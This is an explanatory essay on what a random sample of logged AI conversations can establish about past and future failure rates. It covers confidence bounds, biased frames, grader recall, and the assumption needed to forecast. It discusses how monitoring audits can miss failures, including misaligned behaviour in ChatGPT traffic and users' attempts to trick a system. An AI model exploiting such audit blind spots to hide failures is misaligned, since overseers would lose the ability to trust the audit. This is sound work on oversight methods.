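# What a random sample of logged AI traffic can and cannot say about future traffic

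## Logs, samples and the two claims an auditor might make

A company that runs an AI system usually keeps a traffic log, which records the inputs people send and the system's responses. An auditor who wants to know how often the system misbehaves can draw conversations from the log at random, judge each one against a written rule, and use the results to estimate how common failures are in the whole log. The statistical methods are old and very dependable for this purpose. But the people who rely on such audits mostly want to know how often the system will misbehave in future conversations, and the sample alone is not enough to estimate that.

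In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant handled 10,000,000 conversations last month, and the log contains all of them. An auditor draws 3,000 at random, grades them all, and finds no failures. She now has to decide what she can claim based on this result.

### Why auditors sample

A log of ten million conversations is small by the standards of the largest products. Users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Even so, one reviewer spending two minutes on each conversation (also an invented figure) would need over 330,000 hours to read the smaller log, which is more than 150 years of full-time work. The sample of 3,000 would take 100 hours. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point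 out that the conversations in a traffic log have already taken place, so the only work left is to review and grade them. That work grows with every conversation the auditor adds.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists obstacles besides time and money that practitioners and researchers describe. Human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of a live system. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Some companies respond by letting nobody outside read the text. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations with the company's assistant,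 Claude, without seeing any of them. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers received categories and totals.

A random sample is still useful even when a model can read the whole log. A team at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, measures daily what share of views go to content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing human reviewers with an AI model made the labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper. The team still draws a sample, because the platform serves billions of views a day. Grading every item also wouldn't remove the model's errors. Kawano and colleagues had a small model, gpt-5-nano, predict the satisfaction ratings that users had given to 68,371 chatbot responses,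 and its predictions for individual responses correlated only 0.40 with the real ratings. (Satisfaction is a matter of taste, so compliance with a clear rule should be easier to grade.) One remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses trusted grades on a random sample to correct the model's grades on the whole population.

### Population, frame and draw

The population is the set of items an auditor wants to describe. For her first claim, it is the logged population, meaning the finite set of recorded inputs, with the system's responses, from a stated period and product. The sampling frame is the list she draws the sample from. In the invented case, the frame contains the entire log and the log contains all of the month's traffic, but real frames are rarely so complete.

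Survey statisticians have long faced this problem. Statistics Canada's guide *3.2 Sampling* gives the example of a survey of Canadians aged 15 and over that leaves out the northern territories, reserves, full-time members of the armed forces and people in institutions. The excluded groups make up about 2% of the people the agency wants to describe. According to the guide, researchers must tell users about the difference between the people they want to describe and those the survey could reach, because the results "will apply only to the survey population", the second group.

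AI companies' sampling frames leave out whole classes of customer. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the frame for the three outside studies contained conversations from users on consumer plans during a fixed window in April and May 2026. It contained no data from Team or Enterprise customers, or from companies that use the API to build Claude into their own products. For Claude Code, the programming tool, the frame included only consumer users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's Signals dataset is based on a monthly sample of 100,000 consumer ChatGPT messages from accounts with a declared age of at least 18. The sample excludes enterprise messages, and OpenAI acknowledges in its data notes that the figures therefore probably understate business use. An auditor could not use a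 random sample from either frame, however well drawn, to estimate how often the system fails for a bank that reaches it through an enterprise contract.

A sampling frame can also change while the users stay the same. OpenAI weights its sampled messages by day because its logging infrastructure changed over time. The correction is minor, with no weight above 1.5, but without it a change in record-keeping could be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

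In a random sample, a chance procedure selects items from the frame, and every item has a known, nonzero probability of selection. In the invented case each conversation has the same probability, 3 in 10,000, but the probabilities can differ. Pinterest's system gives a higher probability to items that many people saw and items that a separate model rates as risky, since otherwise a small sample would catch few violations. The estimate corrects for this by giving half the weight to an item with twice the chance of selection. This works only because the team knows the probabilities, and because every item in the frame, including new content that the risk model has not scored, has some chance of selection.

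The conversations that reach human reviewers in ordinary operation usually fail this test. They arrive because a user complained, a filter flagged them or a reviewer noticed something, and nobody knows how likely any given conversation was to be selected. Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the same set of rated responses, for which they knew the true averages. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if the draw had been fair. The estimates were wrong, and larger samples reduced the margin of error without correcting them. The 95% intervals contained the true average much less often than 95% of the time.

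### Failures, graders and the 95% bound

The failure rate is the share of items on which the system's response breaks a stated rule, as judged by a stated grader. Changing the item, the rule or the grader can change the rate. If one of the twenty responses in a conversation breaks the rule, an auditor counts one failure out of one when the item is a conversation and one out of twenty when it is a response. Pinterest counts views, so a bad image that a thousand people saw counts a thousand times as much as one that one person saw. In the invented case, the item is a conversation, which fails if any response in it breaks the rule.

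The grader is the person or model that decides whether a response is a failure. When failures are rare, even a small grader error rate can make many of the flags wrong. Dobi and colleagues consider a true failure rate of 0.1% and a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items. In the invented log, that would mean 10,000 real failures and almost as many false alarms, so about half of the flagged items would be fine. A poorly designed question can also produce false alarms. Anthropic warns its research partners that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial, and recommends including an explicit "nothing notable" option. Privacy protections make such errors harder to notice because they prevent researchers from opening the conversations to check. Some questions that the outside teams had tested on WildChat, a public collection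 of chatbot conversations, produced misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude's traffic.

If an auditor found no failures, the count cannot include false alarms, but it may have missed real failures because a lenient grader will pass a bad response. The invented case assumes a grader who makes neither mistake.

Even then, a clean sample could easily come from a log with a few thousand failures, because the auditor looked at only 3 conversations in every 10,000. She can state a 95% upper confidence bound, which is a ceiling on the log's failure rate from a procedure that is right in at least 95% of repeated draws. Suppose she returned the 3,000 conversations to the log and drew again thousands of times, computing a new ceiling from each sample. The ceilings would vary, but at least 95% of them would be at or above the log's true rate, which stays the same. The ceiling is calculated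 from how rarely a log with a higher failure rate would yield a clean sample. For 3,000 conversations with no failures, it is about 0.1%, or 10,000 conversations in a log of ten million.

The 95% describes how often the method succeeds, not the chance that the log contains no more than 10,000 failures. The true figure either lies within the limits or does not. The standards organisation ASTM (2023), whose standard E2334 covers upper bounds from samples without failures, gives the same account. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics, lists the equivalent mistake for confidence intervals. It adds that the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. The invented case has just two, a properly random draw and an accurate grader, and the auditor can check both.

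### Two claims from one clean sample

With the same 3,000 conversations in front of her, the auditor might write either of these sentences, adding "with 95% confidence" to each:

> At most about 0.1% of last month's logged conversations were failures.

> At most about 0.1% of next month's conversations will be failures.

The first claim follows from the random draw. It is a finite-population certificate, a statement with a confidence level that the failure rate in the logged population is at most some number. Last month's log is a fixed set with a fixed but unknown failure rate, and chance entered only when the auditor picked her sample of 3,000. Kawano and colleagues treat the conversations that a deployed system handled over an evaluation window this way. They note that the resulting intervals need no assumption about any wider source of conversations, and so keep their meaning when the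 system or its users change.

The second sentence does not follow from the first. It concerns future traffic, meaning the inputs the system will receive in a stated later period, and none of those inputs were in the sampling frame. Each logged conversation had a 3 in 10,000 chance of selection, while next month's conversations had no chance. To infer the second sentence from the first, the auditor has to assume some relationship between the two months' traffic, and random sampling does not supply that assumption, however large the sample. Even if she had graded all ten million conversations and found every one acceptable, she would know last month's rate exactly but would still need the assumption.

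The second sentence may still be true. If the product, its users and their habits stay much the same, next month's rate will probably be close to last month's. The auditor may have good reasons to expect that, but she has to give them separately because the 95% does not cover them.

This distinction is familiar in industrial inspection and has recently become explicit in AI testing. ASTM treats a random sample from a finite lot and a sample from an ongoing production process as separate cases. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of guidance on AI benchmarks, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the universe of similar questions. Both can be estimated from the same test results, but the margin of error is wider for the second, and two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the universe.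 The auditor's claim about future traffic is more open to error than NIST's second estimate, because NIST's universe consists by definition of questions like those in the benchmark, while next month's users may not resemble last month's.

This matters because people mostly read audits to learn how a system will behave. A hospital that studies an assurance report before buying an assistant wants to know how it will treat future patients, and a regulator who leaves a product on the market because of such a report is relying on the same kind of forecast. The need for a forecast is clearest in release decisions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate how a new model is likely to behave in real use. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data and has the new model answer in place of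 the old one. The questions still come from past traffic, which OpenAI cautions may not match later use after a major product change, a new tool, a world event or a change of season.

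## What a random sample from a log establishes

The auditor's claim about last month treats the log as fixed, so the only randomness is in which items she samples. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) calls this the design-based framework and also describes a second framework, which treats the items themselves as random draws from a wider source.

### Deriving the ceiling

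Suppose the log holds N conversations, of which D are failures. The first conversation the auditor draws is acceptable with probability (N − D)/N. She doesn't put it back, so if it was acceptable, the second is acceptable with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on through all n draws. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of a clean sample:

$$P(\text{clean}) = \frac{N-D}{N}\cdot\frac{N-D-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-D-n+1}{N-n+1} = \binom{N-D}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

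This is the zero-failure case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a fixed collection containing two kinds of item.

The auditor knows N and n, so she can try different values of D. If the log had 1,000 failures, a sample of 3,000 would contain no failures 74% of the time. With 5,000 failures, the figure is 22%, and with 20,000 it is about 0.25%. She rules out every D for which a sample with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining D, and so her upper bound, is 9,979, or 0.0998% of the log.

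Statisticians call this procedure inverting a test, because it tests every possible value of the unknown number and keeps those the test does not reject. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) uses it to build the shortest possible two-sided intervals for fixed populations. Two-sided intervals split the 5% between a lower and an upper limit, so an auditor who takes the upper end of a standard two-sided 95% interval from her software will get about 0.123%. That figure is also valid, but higher than necessary if she only wants an upper limit.

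The method is right at least 95% of the time, however many failures the log contains. If the log has 9,979 failures or fewer, the ceiling cannot be too low, because a sample with no failures gives a ceiling of 9,979 and any failures in the sample raise it. If the log has more, the ceiling is too low only when the sample has unusually few failures, and the 5% cut-off keeps the chance of that to at most 5%. For example, if the log had 20,000 failures, the auditor would state too low a ceiling only if she found one failure or none, which would happen in about 1.7% of draws.

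A clean sample is much weaker evidence about where the rate lies below the ceiling. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures this by comparing how probable a clean result is under two candidate rates. For a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it hardly distinguishes them. For the auditor's 3,000 conversations, the ratio between the same two rates is 0.22, which is fairly informative. But between 0.01% and 0.005% the ratio is 0.86, so the auditor has learned almost nothing about which is closer to the truth.

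### The rule of three

When the sample is a small part of the log, removing one conversation barely changes the proportion of failures among the rest, so the chance of a clean sample is very close to (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate D/N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the ceiling is about 3/n. For 3,000 conversations, this approximation gives 0.1% and the exact calculation gives 0.0998%.

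Kaur traces the 3/n formula to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and doctors have used it for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have performed a procedure many times without a particular disaster. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without one should allow for a risk of up to 1%. The surgeon wants an estimate that includes future patients, so this use of the formula assumes that they will resemble past ones. The auditor gets the same number without that assumption because her claim covers only the log she sampled.

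By the same rule, a ceiling of 0.01% requires about 30,000 clean conversations and 1,000 hours of grading instead of 100. Each further tenfold reduction in the ceiling multiplies the work by roughly ten.

If the auditor finds one failure in 3,000 conversations, she looks for the largest D that would produce *at most one* failure at least 5% of the time. The ceiling rises to about 0.16% of the log, or 15,800 conversations. With three failures, the same method gives a ceiling of about 0.26%, although the failure rate in the sample is only 0.1%. To keep the ceiling at 0.1%, she would have to grade about 4,740 conversations to allow for one failure, or about 7,750 to allow for three.

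Factory inspectors face the same tradeoff. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes a scheme in which an inspector draws n items from a batch and rejects the batch if more than c are defective. The buyer names an unacceptable defect level and wants little chance of accepting a batch that bad, while the seller wants little chance of having a good batch rejected. A plan that samples 3,000 items and rejects the batch if any are defective protects the buyer well against a defect rate of 0.1%, but it would also reject a batch with a rate of only 0.01% about 26% of the time. A company whose system fails that rarely should therefore expect some of its audits to turn up a failure.

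These figures all assume that the auditor fixed the sample size beforehand and reports the sample she drew. If she instead discards any sample that contains a failure and draws another, a log with a failure rate at the ceiling has more chances to pass. It passes a single attempt 5% of the time, at least one of two attempts almost 10% of the time, and at least one of ten about 40% of the time. NIST describes double sampling plans that allow a second draw, but the inspector must combine both sets of results and use a rule designed for two stages. An auditor who wants to decide when to stop while watching the results can use the bounds developed in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020), which remain valid throughout.

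### Why the size of the log hardly matters

The table gives the ceiling from a clean sample of 3,000 for logs of very different sizes, because readers often object that 3,000 conversations cannot represent ten million.

| Conversations in the log | Most failures the clean sample leaves possible | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.080% |
| 100,000 | 98 | 0.098% |
| 1,000,000 | 996 | 0.0996% |
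| 10,000,000 | 9,979 | 0.0998% |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 998,000 | 0.0998% |

The chance that a draw lands on a failure is about D/N, the share of failures in the log, regardless of the log's size. The size matters only when the sample is a large part of the log. In the smallest log, the auditor has read 30% of the conversations, so fewer unread ones remain that could be failures, and the ceiling drops to 0.08%.

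Log size can also matter at the other extreme, when the auditor wants a very low ceiling on the failure rate in a large log. To show that ten million conversations include at most ten failures, a rate of one in a million, the rule of three gives a clean sample of 3 million. The exact formula requires about 2.4 million, because a sample that large covers nearly a quarter of the log, but grading it would still take 80,000 hours.

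The number of failures that could remain grows with the size of the log. If a random sample of 3,000 from a billion conversations contains no failures, the log could still contain almost a million. People dealing with the consequences may care more about that number than about the percentage.

### What the calculation does not assume

The formula contains only N, D and n, so the auditor needs no theory of how the failures arose and doesn't need the inputs to be independent of one another. Suppose a faulty update caused 8,000 failures within an hour while the rest of the month was almost spotless, or one customer's script sent the same failing prompt 5,000 times. The failures would be highly dependent and the month unstable, but a random draw of 3,000 conversations from the whole log would include failures exactly as often as if the same number of failures had been unrelated.

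The sample also remains valid if users behaved strategically. If someone spent the month trying to trick the system, their successful attempts are in the log as ordinary failures, each with a 3 in 10,000 chance of selection. To hide them, the attacker would have to know or influence the auditor's draw, which is impossible if the draw is properly random and made after the log has closed.

The guarantee applies to the log as a whole, however, and small groups within it may fail far more often than the ceiling.

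### Drawing whole users

The auditor may draw users instead of conversations, perhaps because the company stores its log by account, or because a grader might need to see a person's earlier conversations to judge the latest one. Suppose the ten million conversations came from 500,000 users with 20 conversations each. She draws 150 users at random and grades all their conversations. She has again read 3,000 conversations and found no failures.

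This sample supports a much weaker claim. One person's conversations tend to resemble one another, so after reading a few of them she learns less from the next than she would from another user's. In the worst case, the system fails either in all of a user's conversations or in none. She then effectively has 150 observations, and her ceiling is about 3/150, or 2%, twenty times the earlier figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how this effect varies for benchmark questions that come in related groups, from perfectly correlated results, where each group counts as one observation, to uncorrelated results, where grouping makes no difference.

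The design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate, is the usual measure of where a sample falls on this scale. For groups of equal size B, it is approximately 1 + ρ(B − 1), where ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to texts written by the same person and notes that a design effect of 1.5 makes an ordinary confidence interval about 22.5% wider, because the width grows with the square root of the design effect.

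Grouping has a larger effect on a clean sample. The ceiling is 3 divided by the sample size, so if the auditor allows for grouping by dividing the sample size by the design effect, she multiplies the ceiling by the design effect. With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and her ceiling rises from 0.1% to about 0.29%.

An auditor cannot estimate the correlation from a clean sample, because without failures there is no variation between or within users to compare. The auditor must either take a value of ρ from elsewhere, which adds an assumption, or report the worst case of 2%. Even that figure assumes that users are equally active. If the 2% of users who might be affected include the most active, they could account for far more than 2% of the conversations. Drawing conversations individually is simpler when the log allows it.

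### Traffic that never reached the sampling frame

OpenAI has described the gaps in one of its sampling frames in unusual detail. The full paper on its simulated deployments, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Besides the conversations of users who don't share their data for model improvement, the researchers left out of the main experiments:

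- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode
- traffic from OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise
- API traffic, which comes from other companies' products
- Codex, OpenAI's coding tool
- every conversation with a file attached, because their processing pipeline could not handle them

Williams and colleagues also considered only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models. They therefore describe their misbehaviour rates as most representative of a "filtered slice" of production traffic.

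Each exclusion has an understandable reason, and several protect users, but the system may well fail at a different rate on the omitted traffic. A model can go wrong in summarizing an uploaded contract in ways that it can't in answering a short typed question. People who decline to share data or switch to a temporary chat may do so because the subject is sensitive. A larger sample from the same frame cannot show whether the system fails more often in these conversations.

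The auditor can at least calculate how much a gap in her frame could raise the ceiling on failures. Suppose the frame omitted 5% of the month's conversations. Her clean sample limits failures to 0.0998% of the remaining 95%. If she knows nothing about the missing part, she has to allow that every conversation in it may have failed, which raises the ceiling for the whole month to just over 5%. The sample doesn't rule out a rate that high, though nobody expects it. For a tighter figure, she would need to sample the missing traffic too or give a separate argument about it. Otherwise she should name the frame in her claim and limit the claim to it.

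### Conversations that someone flagged

Companies often have many conversations that people reviewed after a complaint or an automatic flag. These are a poor substitute for a new random sample because they over-represent some failures and miss others. Dobi and colleagues argue that user reports are an incomplete guide to harmful content at Pinterest because people under-report many harms, rare categories produce too few reports to analyse, and some users don't report material they were looking for. Across Pinterest's policies, the measured share of violating views correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. The problem is worse for an AI assistant, because a user who asked for forbidden instructions and received them has no reason to complain.

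Kawano and colleagues use their experiment with the rated chatbot responses to argue that probability sampling should be the foundation of AI evaluation. In the dataset, PRISM, people compared responses from different models and chose one to continue with. They rated the chosen responses 81.7 out of 100 on average and the others 54.1. In the biased samples, a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one. In a 5% sample, the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion was only about 0.03, which would be easy to overlook. The two averages imply that this bias lowers estimated satisfaction by roughly four points. Kawano and colleagues compare the bias to that of a typical online survey panel that people join by choice.

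A larger biased sample only makes an analyst surer of the wrong answer, which the statistician Xiao-Li Meng called the Big Data Paradox. Prediction-powered inference doesn't help, because a biased sample of trusted grades gives a biased measurement of the model grader's errors. An analyst could try to model how responses were selected, but Kawano and colleagues point out that nobody can check such a model using only the selected responses.

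A similar argument for random sampling applies to benchmarks, where the evaluator controls the selection and could try to choose a small set of especially informative questions. In a 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, no such method consistently beat a plain random subset once the model under test was more accurate than the models used to design the method. Selecting questions this way may therefore not improve precision, and the evaluator loses the known chance of selection that random sampling gives each question.

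The same bias would nearly double the auditor's upper bound on the failure rate. If failing conversations were 0.54 times as likely as others to reach her, a clean set of 3,000 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.185%. If some kind of failure could never reach her, perhaps because the affected users deleted their chats, a clean set of any size would provide no evidence about it.

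Flagged conversations are still worth grading because the failures confirmed among them set a minimum for the whole log. The auditor can combine them with a random sample to set a maximum. Suppose users and filters flagged 2,000 conversations. She grades them all and finds 600 failures, then draws 3,000 at random from the unflagged remainder and finds none. The clean sample limits failures in the remainder to 9,977, so the whole log contains at most 10,577, or about 0.106% of conversations. This limit is valid because she graded every flagged conversation and gave every other conversation a known chance of selection.

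### Failures the grader misses

The calculation so far assumes a perfect grader. Suppose instead that the grader misses 20% of real failures and that the auditor again sees no flags in 3,000 conversations. The upper bound of 0.0998% of the log now applies only to failures this grader would catch. If those make up 80% of all failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 0.0998% divided by 0.8, or about 0.125%.

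The general relation also has to allow for false alarms. Dobi and colleagues write the measured rate as rθ + f(1 − θ), where θ is the true failure rate, r is the grader's recall (the share of real failures it flags) and f is the share of acceptable items that it flags by mistake. Solving for θ gives a standard correction from medical testing, named after Rogan and Gladen:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

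*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to accuracy scores that a model assigns, and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in r and f.

Pinterest wants an accurate estimate of rare violations, so false alarms are its larger worry. An auditor who wants a ceiling worries more about missed failures, which can make the ceiling too low. If she ignores false alarms, the ceiling is higher than necessary but still valid.

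Recall is also harder to measure than f. The auditor has plenty of acceptable conversations from which to estimate f, but to estimate r she needs real failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three. Suppose she obtains 50 known failures elsewhere and the grader catches 40 of them. The estimate of recall is 80%, but she can say with 95% confidence only that it is at least about 68%. Using that value raises the ceiling to 0.15%. She can guarantee only 90% confidence in this ceiling, because it relies on two statements that each have a 5% chance of error.

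The 50 failures must also resemble the ones in the log. If they came from user complaints and were mostly blatant, the grader will look better than it is. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by estimating r and f on a small subsample drawn with the same random design as the main measurement. Pinterest can do this for rare violations partly because its design is more likely to select items that look risky, so the subsample contains more violations.

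The bound that even a very large audit can support depends on its recall. Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic above a detectable rate. They had about 700,000 conversations, for which the rule of three would give an upper bound of roughly 0.0004%. Their threshold was 0.00286%, nearly seven times higher, because they counted on the audit to notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for as many as ten new types at once. They also had to assume that the audit would always notice a type that appeared at least ten times. If it missed some, behaviours more common than the threshold could have gone unnoticed.

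### Logged responses and new ones

The certificate covers the responses that users received. An auditor who feeds the logged inputs back into the system and grades the new responses is studying a different population, even if the model hasn't changed.

A chatbot can answer the same input differently each time. Suppose a log contains 10,000 inputs that each cause a failure one time in ten. About 1,000 of the recorded responses will be failures. Running the same inputs again would also produce about 1,000 failures, but about 900 of them would be on inputs that the chatbot handled acceptably the first time. A log with no failures may therefore contain inputs on which the chatbot sometimes fails.

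Test conditions may also differ from live use, where a model may search the web, open files or call other software. A test set-up can only partly reproduce these actions. Williams and colleagues measure the resulting error by having a model answer again in conversations from its own live traffic, then comparing its failure rate with that of the original responses. They call the difference environment fidelity error, and it accounted for most of their largest forecasting errors.

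Grading new responses can still be useful, and it is the only option for a model that nobody has used yet. If the auditor draws 3,000 logged inputs at random, has the model answer each one separately and finds no failures, the 3/n rule again gives a ceiling of about 0.1%. That ceiling applies to the model's average chance of failing on last month's inputs under the conditions of the re-run.

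## The assumption needed to speak about next month

The hospital that may buy the assistant needs a forecast, so the auditor has to tell which questions she can answer from her sample alone. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a test for this that requires no mathematics.

### Deming's test

Deming sorted statistical studies by what people intend to do with the results. In an enumerative study, they act on the material they have counted, as when a merchant tests samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. In an analytic study, they act on the process that produced the material. For example, a farmer compares two varieties of wheat to decide what to plant next. Deming wrote a 1953 paper on the distinction, according to the Deming Cooperative, to show what goes wrong when people confuse the two uses of data.

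Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) describes the test, which is whether any doubt would remain if a complete count replaced the sample. A merchant who tested every ton of a ship's cargo would know what it was carrying, apart from errors in the testing, but a factory that inspected every item it made last week still wouldn't know how next week's would turn out. Provost (2011) applied the same test to health care, where the items are patients or clinics.

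Suppose the auditor graded the whole log and found 10,000 failures. *What's more general than a whole population?* (2015), which discusses medical research on near-complete records such as national cancer registries, explains that the correction for sampling from a finite population shrinks the standard error towards zero as the sample approaches the whole. The auditor's standard error would therefore be zero, but she still wouldn't know next month's rate, so the standard error can't measure her uncertainty about it.

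Deming's *Uncertainties in Statistical Data, and Their Relation to the Design and Management* (1961) divides responsibility for a survey. The statistician is responsible for estimating how close the sample result is likely to be to that of a complete count of the frame. People who know the subject must draw any conclusions about materials or conditions outside the frame.

Two of Deming's cases show the uses and limits of expert knowledge in prediction. A railway that hauled iron-ore pellets found, in two years of tests, that the number of loaded cars in a train had little to do with the average weight of pellets per car. Its engineers and accountants applied the result to later years because they were confident it would hold. Deming thought this reasonable, but he noted that statistical theory could not have predicted that the result would hold. If the engineers had written down why they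 expected later trains to behave like the ones they tested, they would have had a bridging argument, meaning the stated reasons for carrying a result from the population sampled to a different one. In the other case, an airline wrote to Deming that nine of its new aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before they entered service. He asked how past tests could cover every future condition.

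An auditor can compute her risk of error on the assumption that next month resembles last month in some specified way, but she can't compute the chance that this assumption will hold. Deming held that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic problem, which is too strong unless we read it as a claim about the unconditional risk. He allowed for conditional formulas like the auditor's, though he called them weak.

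### Lots, processes and ballots

Factory inspectors use separate sampling plans for the two questions. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* gives the standard definitions. In a Type A plan, the sample represents a single lot, and the lot's chance of passing depends on how many defective items it contains. The inspector uses the hypergeometric distribution, as the auditor did for her log. In a Type B plan, the sample represents a series of lots, and the chance of passing depends on the proportion of defective items the process produces. The inspector uses the binomial distribution, which describes independent draws with the same probability of a defect each time.

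Suppose an inspector tests 300 valves from a lot of 1,000 and finds no defects. Under Type A, he can say with 95% confidence that the lot contains at most 8 defective valves, or 0.8%. Under Type B, the upper limit on the process's defect rate is about 1%. The limit for the lot is lower because he has tested 30% of the lot but only a negligible share of what the process could produce. A buyer paying for this lot needs the 0.8%, while one signing a contract for a year's supply needs a figure for the process. The 1% applies to later lots only if the factory keeps working as it did. If it switches to cheaper steel next week, the 1% may be badly wrong for the year's supply, although the 0.8% is still as good an estimate for this lot as before.

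An election audit is an example of the first kind. Suppose voters cast 1,000,000 paper ballots in a two-candidate race, and the counting machines report a lead of 20,000 votes. A misread ballot changes the lead by at most two votes, so if the reported winner did not win, the machines must have misread at least 10,000 ballots, or 1%. Officials draw 300 ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record. If 1% or more were wrong, they would find no discrepancy less than 5% of the time. A sample with no discrepancies is therefore good evidence that the reported winner won. The officials needn't assume anything about the next election, because the audit concerns only the ballots already cast, and a full hand count of those would settle the result.

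The finite-population certificate is also a complete answer to some questions about AI systems, such as how many refunds a company owes if it promised one for every failed conversation in March, or how many users a regulator should count as having received prohibited advice that month. The hospital's question is more like that of the buyer signing the contract, because it is about the future.

### The added premise

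Here is the auditor's route from a clean sample to a forecast:

1. The auditor drew 3,000 of the logged conversations at random, and an accurate grader found no failures.
2. So, with 95% confidence, last month's failure rate was at most about 0.1%.
3. *Added premise:* last month's conversations and next month's are random draws from one source.
4. So, with 95% confidence, next month's failure rate will be at most about 0.1%.

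Claims about next month's traffic require an added assumption that the log and future traffic are both random draws from the same source of inputs, which statisticians call a superpopulation.

This is a strong assumption. Users have to send the same mix of requests in both months, apart from chance. The system also has to respond to a given request as it did before, so a model update between the two months could violate the assumption even if users typed the same words. The grader has to apply the same rule in both months, too.

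A somewhat weaker premise will also do. Items are exchangeable if their joint probabilities would be the same in any order, so that being logged or being future carries no information. Let Xᵢ be 1 if conversation i is a failure and 0 if it isn't, and number the N logged conversations and the M future ones from 1 to N + M. Exchangeability then means that

$$P(X_1=x_1,\ldots,X_{N+M}=x_{N+M})=P(X_{\pi(1)}=x_1,\ldots,X_{\pi(N+M)}=x_{N+M})$$

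for every reordering π. If someone shuffled the dates on all the conversations, no pattern of failures would become more or less probable.

Exchangeability allows the conversations to be dependent. Nobody knows the system's true failure rate, so each graded conversation changes what the auditor should expect of the others. But exchangeability rules out any link between failures and time. The faulty update that caused 8,000 failures within an hour didn't invalidate the claim about the log, but it violates exchangeability because it affected the conversations from that hour and not the others.

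*Sample size determination with a pilot study* describes ordinary random sampling in the same terms, as a selection from an exchangeable population that belongs to a larger exchangeable superpopulation. The auditor has good grounds for assuming exchangeability within the log, because she chose the conversations to grade at random, so they differ from the ungraded ones only by chance. But next month's conversations are separated from the logged ones by date, and people's habits, the news and the company's release schedule all vary with the date.

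Survey researchers face a similar problem when people don't respond. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, notes that early analysts often tabulated only the answers they had received, and that the assumption this required, that the missing answers were exchangeable with the rest, was often unreasonable. In the auditor's case, all of next month's conversations are missing.

If she accepts exchangeability, she can treat her 3,000 graded conversations as a random sample from a combined set of those 3,000 and next month's 10,000,000. Applying the hypergeometric formula used for the log to this combined set gives a ceiling of 9,982 failures next month, three more than last month's ceiling of 9,979.

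If the conversations were exactly exchangeable, a random draw would be unnecessary. The first 3,000 conversations of the month would have served just as well, since any 3,000 chosen without regard to the outcome would be equally informative. The random draw therefore adds nothing to the argument about next month, although the claim about last month depends entirely on it.

### How little the arithmetic changes

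The same closeness appears in the standard formulas for sampling error. They use s², the variance of a single graded item, which is very nearly p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no outcome with failure rate p.

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of an estimate into two parts. The first is the gap between the sample and the finite population, and the second is the gap between that population and the source assumed to have produced it. For a simple random sample of n conversations from a log of N, the first gap has variance s²(1/n − 1/N) and the second has variance s²/N, so the gap between the sample and the source has variance s²/n. A future month of M conversations also departs from the source by chance, with variance s²/M, so the gap between the sample and that month has variance s²(1/n + 1/M).

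The table applies the three formulas to a sample of 3,000, with ten million conversations in each month and a true failure rate of 0.1%. (A sample with no failures would give an estimated s² of zero, so the example needs an assumed rate.)

| Rate the auditor wants to know | Error variance | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's log | s²(1/n − 1/N) | 0.057697 |
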